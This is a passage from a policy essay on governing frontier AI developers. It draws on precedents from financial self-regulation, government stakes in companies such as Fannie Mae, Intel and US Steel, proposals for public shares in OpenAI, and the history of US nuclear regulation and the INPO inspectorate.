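Much of FINRA's work involves known kinds of misconduct, such as a broker trading too often in a client's account to earn commissions, whereas researchers do not yet agree on how to measure the dangers of a frontier model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that, unlike FINRA, an AI regulator would have to protect national security secrets produced by its tests, and that early access to every developer's models would make it a prime target for spies. The paper recommends that industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the safety standards. This would keep developers' money out of the decision where they have the most to gain from leniency.

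Staff would be hard to find and hard to keep independent. Most people who can test a frontier model work for a developer, used to, or could earn far more by joining one. Ball himself disclosed in June that OpenAI was about to employ him. He had earlier suggested that certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, that recent industry employees stay off certifiers' boards, and that the law limit the proportion of staff from industry. Strict limits can also make posts harder to fill. The administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, the government's testing center, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor resigned after about three months.

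### Overseeing a body that knows more

The SEC missed Madoff's fraud despite having regulated securities since the 1930s, and it has no comparable experience with AI. CAISI is the more obvious overseer, but its $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, an overseer that knows much less than the body it supervises will approve most of what that body recommends. The government would then have formal authority, but the industry-funded body would have real authority, as would the developers if the body relied on their data.

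The Madoff case suggests that an overseer can make up for some of this. The SEC's examiners needed records from someone other than Madoff, not more skill at trading than he had. An AI overseer could likewise insist on its own access to models and rerun a sample of the body's tests. It could also submit a model with a known hidden flaw to see whether the body found it, and give the body's staff a confidential way to report pressure from developers.

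A small government team could do all of that. It would have more trouble deciding within days whether the body was right to refuse a particular model. If courts extend the Alpine ruling to AI, the government may have to make that decision before any refusal takes effect.

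## Government shares in private companies, from Fannie Mae to OpenAI

A government that owns part of an AI developer may get a share of its profits, a vote or a seat on its board, while a regulator oversees the developer from outside. In 2026 OpenAI discussed giving the American government about 5% of the company, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take 50% of every large AI company. The United States had already combined private ownership with public purposes for decades at two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which it had to rescue in 2008.

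### What a share gives its owner

An ordinary share usually gives its holder a portion of any dividends and a vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and the election of directors. The directors choose the chief executive and approve major plans, while managers run the company and normally decide when a product is ready. Even a shareholder with many votes is therefore two steps away from the decision to release a model. A stake with no votes gives its holder a share of the profits but does not change who has authority over the company.

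A board seat gives a government access to internal documents as well as a vote. But a director generally owes a duty to the company and its shareholders, not to whoever appointed them. A golden share may give a government a veto without any right to profits. Britain kept such shares in the defense companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce when it privatized them in the 1980s, mainly to limit foreign control. The shares cover only a few well-known matters and have caused little trouble.

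In March 2009, before the government owned any of General Motors, the Obama administration forced out the company's chief executive by making his departure a condition of further loans. The government later received about 60% of the shares in return for nearly $50 billion, and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold them, according to Fortune (2025).

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress created Fannie Mae as a government agency in 1938 and turned it over to private shareholders in 1968. It created Freddie Mac in 1970. Both companies buy mortgages from lenders, which gives the lenders money to make new loans. The companies keep some of these mortgages and bundle others into securities, promising to pay investors if the borrowers don't.

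Private shareholders received the profits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but each company had a federal charter that gave it the public purpose of keeping money flowing into housing. The charters exempted the companies from state and local income taxes and let each borrow up to $2.25 billion from the Treasury. The president could appoint 5 of each company's 18 directors, but these five had the same duty to shareholders as the other 13, so they gave the public little independent say. The Bush administration stopped appointing them in 2004.

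The companies' securities carried a notice that the government did not guarantee them. Investors assumed the government would pay anyway, because they thought the companies were too important to the housing market to fail, so they lent to them at lower rates than to similar private firms. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the assumed guarantee and the companies' other privileges were worth $10.6 billion in 2000. Home buyers got most of the benefit through cheaper mortgages, but the companies kept more than a third.

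The assumed guarantee also removed a normal limit on risk. Suppose a company has $2 of its shareholders' money and borrows $98 to buy $100 of mortgages. If the mortgages earn one percentage point more than the debt costs, the shareholders make about $1 a year, a return of 50%. If the mortgages lose 5% of their value, the shareholders lose their $2 and somebody else loses the other $3. Lenders who expected to bear that $3 loss would charge more as the company borrowed more, but they would have no reason to if they expected the government to bear it.

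A regulator could have set the limit instead, but the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which Congress created in 1992, was too weak. Congress had written low capital requirements into law and controlled the office's annual budget, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008. The office was part of the housing department, which also set the companies' targets for lending to lower-income buyers. By the end of 2007, the companies had only about $1 of capital for every $75 of mortgages they owned or guaranteed. In March 2008, as other lenders pulled back, the office reduced the extra capital it had required after the companies' accounting scandals so that they could buy more mortgages.

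In September 2008 a new regulator took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives. The Treasury promised to cover their losses in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock. It eventually paid in about $191 billion. By the end of 2019 it had received about $301 billion in dividends, so taxpayers came out ahead in cash. That comparison leaves out what a private investor would have charged for taking that risk during a financial crisis.

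### Whether mixed ownership was to blame

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had contributed to the 2008 crisis but were not a primary cause, and that they had followed Wall Street into risky mortgages rather than leading it. Among borrowers with low credit scores, 6.2% of the two companies' loans were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of loans that other firms had turned into securities. Britain, Ireland and Spain had housing booms without any equivalent of Fannie Mae. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, investment banks with no public charter, also borrowed more than $30 for each dollar of capital.

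Commissioner Peter Wallison dissented, blaming government housing policy, including the lending targets, for creating the demand for weak mortgages. The delinquency figures are hard to reconcile with his view, since private firms with no targets to meet had packaged most of the worst loans.

The commission's account is more convincing about the crash itself, but it does not explain why two companies at the center of the American housing market had so little capital when house prices fell, or why taxpayers had to cover their losses. The mix of private profit and public backing explains both well. Shareholders wanted growth and politicians wanted cheap mortgages, so neither had much reason to make the companies hold more capital. The government was lenient with the companies even though it did not own shares in them.

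### US Steel and Intel

President Trump has taken stakes in far more companies than his recent predecessors. The Cato Institute counted roughly 20 stakes, including golden shares and rights to buy stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Two of them, both from 2025, show how differently a government can use a share.

In June 2025 the Trump administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel on condition that the government received a golden share. The share gives the government no claim to profits, but US Steel needs government consent to move its headquarters, send production abroad or close certain plants. The government can also appoint one director. Trump personally holds this consent power while he is president, and after that it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

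The golden share was tested within three months, when US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The company would keep paying the roughly 800 workers so it could argue that it was not closing the plant. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to stop the plan. US Steel then dropped it. The government thus got the company to reverse a decision it had already announced, even though the share's terms left room for argument.

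The Intel stake has given the government money but little formal authority. In August 2025 the chipmaker gave it 9.9% of the company in exchange for grants, most of which Congress had provided for chip factories. Trump told Fortune (2026) that he had asked the chief executive for 10% "for free." Commerce Secretary Lutnick had promised non-voting shares. The final agreement gave the government voting shares but no board seat, and required it to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Axios reported in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* that the shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, though in a strong market for all chip stocks.

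Some analysts expected other companies to buy more from Intel to please the president. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel a month after the government did, but its chief executive said the administration had no part in the deal. The analysts' claim is hard to prove or disprove because companies have many reasons to invest in a chipmaker with government backing.

### China's special shares

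Since about 2020 Chinese state investors have bought stakes of 1% in the domestic units of several technology companies. Weibo, a social network, disclosed to American investors that a state-owned firm had paid about $1.5 million for such a stake. The stake let the firm appoint one of the unit's three directors and veto certain decisions on content and future financing. In 2021 another state firm took 1% and one of three board seats in ByteDance's main Chinese unit, which holds licenses for its domestic apps. A state fund bought into an Alibaba media unit in 2023.

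The effect of these shares is hard to isolate because the state already had so much power over the companies. In 2018 regulators permanently closed one of ByteDance's most popular apps, and the company's founder publicly apologized and promised to hire thousands more people to review content. In 2020 they halted the finance company Ant Group's public offering days before trading was due to begin. They needed no special shares to do either. A board seat probably lets officials learn of a company's plans earlier and object quietly. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the state already had formal authority, and the seat adds the information it needs for real authority.

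An American government could use a board seat at a developer in the same way. It could learn about a training run or an internal deployment long before a review at release, without stretching an export law. The danger is again that outsiders would not know what the director had asked the company to do.

### OpenAI's offer

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and in other companies that use AI, and give the returns to citizens. By early June, senior officials were talking to developers about giving up shares voluntarily. Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner" in the companies and that people would like AI better if they shared in its success.

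At the start of July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake and wanted other developers to give similar stakes. The report came days after officials delayed the general release of GPT-5.6. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the idea looked like a "political move" to win favor. The timing fits that suspicion, but Altman had been suggesting the idea for more than a year before the delay.

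The proposed 5% stake is large for OpenAI but would give each citizen little money. Investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu*, so the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. A fund that paid out 5% of the stake's value every year would give each person about $9 a year.

Nobody has settled whether the shares would carry votes. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reported that White House officials also disagreed about who should hold them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into "Trump accounts," the investment accounts the government is opening for children, while Lutnick wanted to put them into a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). If the shares carried votes, officials could cast all of them under Lutnick's plan.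 Under Bessent's plan, the law would have to specify who voted on behalf of millions of children.

Axios reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, since the administration had used existing chip-subsidy law to take the Intel stake. The talks were still very preliminary in July. When *TIME* asked Trump in the fall about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He flatly rejected nationalizing the developers.

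### Sanders's bill

Sanders wants the government to have control as well as money. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI, AI computing or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of every class. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, reducing an investor's 10% stake to 5%. Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from AI.

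Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares and choose directors for each company. The president would appoint them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years. The president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty, though Trump had already fired members of other commissions with similar protection.

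The bill would fix the main weakness of the public directors at Fannie Mae. The government's directors would have to promote safety, workers' welfare, competition, the environment and the company's solvency, even at the expense of its profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that this would turn companies into tools of political agendas. The think tank also predicts that suppliers would compete for the White House's favor rather than on quality.

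With exactly half the votes, the government could block a motion that needs a majority but could not pass one. If managers already had authority to release models, they could keep releasing them by default unless the government's directors found at least one ally on an evenly divided board to take that authority away. The government would often find an ally, because the other half of the shares would belong to many investors, but it could not count on one when the company's profits were at stake.

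Another clause would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, which could prevent the most useful thing a common owner might do. If the commission voted at five developers to delay their next models by three months, a court might well call that coordination, even if the purpose was safety. The bill would also not cover a developer that built a dangerous model but sold nothing, because it would have no revenue.

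Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. Those payments would total about $350 billion a year. Sanders told Roll Call that the money would come from dividends, since the fund could not sell its shares (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends, because half would go to their other shareholders. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies made no profit.

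The bill had one sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse with the current Congress in early January. AP's December list of leading AI proposals for the new Congress did not include public ownership, and Sanders himself was by then campaigning to ban superintelligence.

### Anthropic's position

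Anthropic has supported sharing AI's profits but has shown less interest in giving shares to the government. Its earlier ideas for economic policy included national wealth funds with stakes in AI, but in June a person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that the company was not discussing a stake with the administration. Dario Amodei wrote that month that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if many people lost their jobs. He also mentioned investment accounts for everyone.

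Taxes and accounts of this kind would spread the money without giving officials votes in the company. In November, the day after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Bessent said one of its founders would make a large gift to Trump accounts, according to CNA's *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*. That gift would not commit the company to anything.

| Arrangement | Government's claim on profits | Votes and directors | Result so far |
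|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008 | None, apart from taxes | President could appoint 5 of 18 directors | Little restraint on risk; rescue in 2008 |
| US Steel | None | One director, plus a veto over named decisions | Company reversed a production cut |
| Intel | 9.9% | Votes mostly with the board; no director | Large gain on paper |
| Weibo's Chinese unit | 1% | One of three directors, plus a veto over some decisions | Hard to separate from the state's other powers |
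| OpenAI's offer | About 5% | Not settled | No agreement announced |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes, plus directors | Stuck in committee |

### Whether an owner would block its own model

Nat Purser, then at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, warned that a government with shares in a developer might not enforce safety rules that lowered the value of its investment. Suppose blocking a model would cut OpenAI's value by $50 billion. The government would lose $2.5 billion on paper if it held a 5% stake, and $25 billion if it held 50%.

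But the government already has a financial interest in developers because it taxes their profits. At the federal rate of 21%, it gets up to $21 of every $100 in profit. A 5% stake would add a claim on about $4 of the remaining $79, and a 50% stake would add a claim on nearly $40. On these figures, OpenAI's offer would increase the existing conflict of interest by about a fifth, while Sanders's bill would almost triple it.

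A small stake could have a large political effect relative to its value. Few voters know how much tax a developer pays, but anyone can look up its share price, and Trump has boasted about the government's gains on Intel. If households received a yearly check, they would also notice when it shrank. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to reduce a budget deficit, and two years later voters elected a successor who had promised to restore it.

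Evidence on how well governments regulate what they own is mixed. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) found that public power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States broke environmental and drinking water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized. The public facilities were wholly government-owned, so the result applies more to Sanders's bill than to a 5% stake.

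Norway has managed the conflict better. The state owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, but a separate agency regulates offshore safety. In 2010, after the company nearly lost control of a well in the North Sea, the agency strongly criticized it and ordered it to review how it planned its wells.

American chip exports are closer to the AI case. In 2025 the administration blocked Nvidia from selling one of its chips to China on security grounds, then reversed the decision. It later got Nvidia and AMD to pay it 15% of their revenue from such sales in return for export licenses. The reversal came before the revenue deal, so money probably did not cause the reversal. But once the government had a share of the sales, stopping them again would have cost it revenue.

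One answer to Purser's objection is to put non-voting shares in an independent fund. That would keep officials from using votes to interfere with the company, which Trump's former adviser David Sacks feared when he warned of "corporate-government fusion" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*), but the government would still have a financial interest in the company. A fund that held shares across the whole economy, as OpenAI's April paper suggested, would do more to address that problem. If a model helped attackers shut down banks and hospitals, the fund would lose money on all of them, so its owner would have a reason to be careful. A fund holding only AI developers would lose much less.

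Separating the owner from the regulator would also help, as it has in Norway, but the American government has been combining the two roles. Lutnick announced the terms of the Intel stake, wants a fund to hold AI shares and signed the export order against Anthropic. His department also houses the government's model testers. To separate the roles, Congress would have to give the shares to someone else and give the regulator its own budget, which the mortgage companies' regulator never had.

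The best argument for a public stake is about legitimacy. Sanders argues that AI is built on the work of millions of people, who should have a say in it and share the proceeds. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, contend that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of such stakes. Shared ownership could make people more willing to accept AI, as Trump hopes, but that would also suit a developer that wanted less regulation. To have a real say, the public would need votes or a veto. A golden share covering the release of weights or the use of a new model for AI research could give the public a say in those decisions without any claim on the profits, but neither OpenAI's offer nor Sanders's bill includes one.

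A government stake might also lead investors to expect a bailout. Sanders's bill would forbid the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. Investors in Fannie Mae had a written warning that the government did not stand behind its debts, but they expected government support anyway, and in 2008 the government provided it.

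## Nuclear energy in the United States: contractors, regulators and industry inspectors

The American government took far more control over nuclear energy than a 5% stake would give it over OpenAI. In 1946 it became the sole owner of the material that bombs and reactors need, and it hired companies and universities to do much of the work. In 1954 it let private companies build reactors under license. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own body of inspectors. People who want the government and AI companies to build models together have borrowed from this history.

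### Public ownership and private contractors

Fissile material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, can sustain the chain reaction that powers a bomb or a reactor. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress gave ownership of all of it to a new Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed. Nobody else could own any, and the commission had to compensate anyone whose material it took over. It could lend material to researchers, but never enough for a weapon. It had to take the material back from borrowers who ignored safety rules or used it for something they had not disclosed.

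The commission also owned every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, but it could hire contractors to run them. These contractors had to submit reports, accept frequent inspections and get permission before subcontracting. Contractors, not the civil service, also ran the commission's early laboratories at Argonne, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Brookhaven, according to Argonne National Laboratory. They employed the scientists and managed their daily work, while the commission decided which large reactors to build and where, and paid for them with money from Congress.

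The commission had even more control over information. The act restricted all data about making nuclear weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided it was safe to publish. The FBI had to investigate people before they saw restricted data. Inventors could not patent a method useful only for making fissile material or weapons, and they had to report it to the commission.

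Congress also set a procedure for disputes between the commission and the armed forces. A military committee could take an objection to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, and either secretary could refer it to the president, whose decision was final. The act had no such procedure for disputes with contractors, so their outcome depended on the contract and on which side needed the other more.

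### The dispute at Oak Ridge

The chemical company Monsanto took over the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1945, while the Army still supervised nuclear research. According to ORNL Review's *High-Flux Years*, the laboratory's own history, an Army colonel named Walter Leber eventually had 54 people monitoring the laboratory, and they checked even the titles of books the library ordered. Monsanto's executive director protested that Leber was interfering in matters the contract left to the company.

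The physicist Eugene Wigner, who directed research, wanted to test using beryllium to reflect neutrons back into a reactor. A similar experiment had killed a scientist at Los Alamos, and the Army had responded with new safety rules. Leber enforced them so strictly that Wigner's tests nearly stopped, until more senior officials let them continue. Wigner insisted that the tests were completely safe, and he may have been right, but the scientist who died at Los Alamos was also an expert. Wigner returned to Princeton in 1947 and later said that he could not stand the bureaucracy.

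The commission took over from the Army in January 1947 and soon had its own dispute with Monsanto. The company wanted to raise its maximum fee from $65,000 to $100,000 a month and to build the laboratory's planned new reactor near its own facilities in Ohio or Missouri. The commission was unenthusiastic about the higher fee and rejected the proposed reactor location, so Monsanto chose not to renew its contract. The commission then negotiated with the University of Chicago, but the two could not agree on who would control salaries, staff policies and auditing. On Christmas Eve the commission's general manager replaced the university with another chemical company, Union Carbide, and moved the reactor project to Argonne.

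The commission prevailed because it owned the buildings and material and controlled the money. The contractors' main power was that they could leave. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the commission held the residual rights of control. Monsanto's wish to build the reactor near its own offices looks like an attempt to gain some of those rights.

The arrangement survived these quarrels. Oak Ridge's reactor design became a model for many university research reactors, and contractors still run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Relations under the same law were sometimes much easier. Argonne National Laboratory describes a period when one of its divisions sent the commission budget requests of only a page or two, and someone from headquarters visited about once a year for an informal chat. A contract that gives the government nearly all the formal authority can leave scientists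 a great deal of freedom, but only as long as officials allow it.

### A regulator that promoted its industry

By the early 1950s, American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. Congress responded with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let private companies build and run reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission. The same commission had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) concluded that a single agency could not do all three well. Both were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the regulatory work from the Atomic Energy Commission.

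A company needed one approval to build a nuclear plant and another to run it. The commission issued a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate safely. Once the company had built the plant, the commission decided whether to let it load fuel and start. Construction could therefore begin while researchers were still answering safety questions, but the commission would face its hardest decision after the company had spent most of the money.

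In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside experts advised that nobody had enough information to be sure it could operate there without endangering the public. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, then told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the commission had not yet decided on the permit. The commission refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor and would give it to Congress only in confidence. In August it granted the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional." One commissioner who voted for it admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but said that waiting might delay an important program.

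Labor unions challenged the permit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side and not the public's. The commission licensed the reactor, and in October 1966 some of its fuel melted after a loose metal plate blocked the coolant. Nobody was hurt. The plate was part of a safety feature that the designers had added late, at the urging of the outside experts. The experts had good reason to doubt the reactor, but this safeguard helped cause the accident, much as Scott Sagan's work on redundancy would predict.

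In 1957 Congress responded to the permit dispute by requiring public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the outside experts' reports. Its staff considered splitting the commission but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have struggled to recruit qualified people. Congress attached the reforms to a law the industry badly wanted, the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and General Electric had threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government insured it against larger claims. The act provided another $500 million.

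### The cooling tests and the end of the commission

Orders for reactors boomed in the late 1960s, and the commission could not keep up. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. Each employee therefore had nearly five times as much work (7 ÷ 1.5). The average review of a construction permit grew from about a year to more than 18 months. Companies were also designing much larger plants, of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when they had only operated plants of about 200 megawatts.

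If a pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water, the fuel could overheat and melt. Engineers trusted the building around a small reactor to contain the damage, but in 1967 a task force concluded that the building around a larger one might fail. Protecting the public now depended on an emergency system that pumped in more water. The Atomic Energy Commission had little evidence that this system worked, and it diverted money from tests of the system to the fast breeder program.

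In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor with a core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the result from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. It then issued temporary safety rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. The hearings that followed lasted 135 days and revealed that the commission's experts disagreed about the rules.

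Some of these problems would have troubled any regulator, since a separate agency would also have had too few staff and little experience with large reactors. Walker and Wellock write that the commission took safety seriously and never claimed that accidents were impossible. Its handling of the Idaho tests is better evidence against having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power. According to their history, the commission was seeking the president's support for the breeder and was under pressure to license plants faster, and publicity about the tests threatened both aims. An agency that only regulated would have had much less reason to hide the tests.

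In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission's rules on environmental reviews made "a mockery" of the law. The commission's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the commission would act as a referee and stop fighting the industry's battles, but this came too late to restore trust. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to another agency.

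Congress could repeat the mistake with AI, because three of the bills before it would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business and exports.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's inspectors

Separating the two jobs did not prevent the worst accident in American nuclear power. On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped. J. Samuel Walker, in *Three Mile Island* (2004), calls the accident the most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation.

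The accident resulted partly from a failure to share information. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but without serious damage. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. Before the end of 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and circulate reports of such incidents.

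Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain why INPO became powerful. The companies were hostages because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company's future depended on the least careful one. Since 1975, the owners of all the country's large reactors have also had to contribute to the cost when an accident at any plant causes more damage than private insurance covers.

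INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers and managers on loan from other utilities, who know from experience what a well-run control room looks like. The team spends about two weeks watching operators, examining maintenance and interviewing staff. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5.

The ratings matter because INPO's president shows each plant's results to the companies' chief executives at their annual meeting. A chief executive with a poor rating has to explain it to peers who could suffer from an accident at that plant. If the company still does not improve, INPO can go to its board of directors.

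The utilities own a mutual company that insures their plants against damage. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers their INPO ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can raise what a utility pays. The NRC requires reactor owners to carry this kind of insurance, so a company that INPO expelled could have trouble keeping its license, although INPO has no legal power to shut a plant.

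### The shutdown of Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the strength and the limits of this pressure. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" and long-standing problems, according to TMIA, a citizens' group that campaigns on nuclear safety. A year later INPO concluded that the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, was still getting worse, but the company did not fix the problems.

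On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant's two working reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. TMIA quotes INPO's president, Zack Pate, as saying the plant was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." INPO also criticized Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan, and the company's chief executive and president both left in early 1988. The reactors did not restart until 1989.

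INPO's inspectors had identified the decline more than two years before the NRC acted, but managers were prepared to ignore their private criticism. That criticism helped to remove the company's leaders only after the shutdown, which did the company far more harm than embarrassment. This arrangement is close to the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described, with INPO handling most problems near the base and the NRC holding the most severe penalty.

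### How well the inspectorate worked

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. Safety systems unexpectedly shut down a typical reactor about seven times a year in 1980 and about once a year by the early 1990s. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Companies closed some of their worst reactors, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep the rest running. Reliability is also not the same as safety, although they overlap, since an emergency shutdown loses a day of sales and indicates that something went wrong. This overlap made INPO's job easier because much of what it asked for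 also made money.

Critics thought the NRC had ceded too much authority to the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, took its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself." It also quoted a commissioner's 1985 warning that the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50%. None happened in the United States, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since the NRC's estimate made that outcome about as likely as an accident.

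The most serious near miss came at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both missed the damage, partly because both relied on what the company told them about the lid. The NRC had suspected a related problem in the autumn of 2001 but let the company delay an inspection by several weeks. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced that decision.

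Secrecy is the most common complaint about INPO. The companies and NRC staff can read its reports, but the public cannot. A group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued for reports that INPO had given to the NRC. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government could withhold information that a company had volunteered and would not normally publish. The court reasoned that companies would otherwise stop volunteering it.

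The argument for keeping INPO's ratings confidential has some merit. Operators are more likely to admit a mistake to a fellow engineer than to someone who will publish it, and a published rating would give every company a reason to argue over its score. But people living near Peach Bottom in 1984 had no right to see INPO's finding that the plant's problems were longstanding. If they had seen it, they might have forced the NRC to act sooner. INPO could publish its ratings after a delay and keep the interviews behind them confidential. Operators would be somewhat less candid, but outsiders could check whether the NRC had acted on bad results.

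### Proposals for a joint AI project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would run a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI companies and cloud providers to partner with the government, somewhat as defense contractors do, and the leading researchers to move to a secure site. He argued that startups could not protect superintelligence from Chinese spies and that no private company should control something so powerful. The project he predicted went much further than soft nationalization, which would have left the companies to build the models. As of December 2026 the government has not created such a project.

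Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, from the same year, proposed a partnership that would also include American allies. Governments and companies would jointly fund a computing cluster that might eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They would start with a pilot and expand it if it worked. Later, chipmakers might sell their best AI chips first, or only, to the project. Belfield's closest model is the program that built the F-35 fighter, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and allies pay for different levels of access. He acknowledges that the program is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

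The project's members would not have equal authority. Belfield considered requiring all members to agree, giving each one vote, or weighting votes by contribution. He thought these rules risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expected the American government to make the decisions after consulting the others. Companies and allies could object or leave. Their position would resemble Monsanto's at Oak Ridge, except that leaving would be even harder if only the project could buy the best chips, because a company that quit would have to give up frontier AI.

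Belfield describes one way to give each party a real veto, which is to build chips that begin a large training run only after every party has approved it with a digital signature. The hardware would enforce this two-consent rule, so no party would have to trust the others to keep their promise. The chips would take years to develop, and the veto would cover the start of training but not what people did with the finished model.

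The proposal would also repeat the old Atomic Energy Commission's combination of promotion and oversight. Belfield wants the international agency that oversees the project to promote AI research and share its benefits too. His model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, has had both tasks since 1957 and still runs serious inspections, so the combination does not always fail. But its inspectors check reactors that belong to its member states, and the agency does not depend on any one project's success.

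Other countries may want a project that the United States does not control. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposed one in which middle-sized powers would pool computing power, researchers and data. It warned that countries relying on American or Chinese models could lose access at any time. That worry looks reasonable now, because seven months later the export order on Fable 5 cut off Anthropic's foreign users overnight. The case that such a project could keep up is weaker, since by the paper's own figures the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and the European Union about 5%.

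### Uranium, weights and chips

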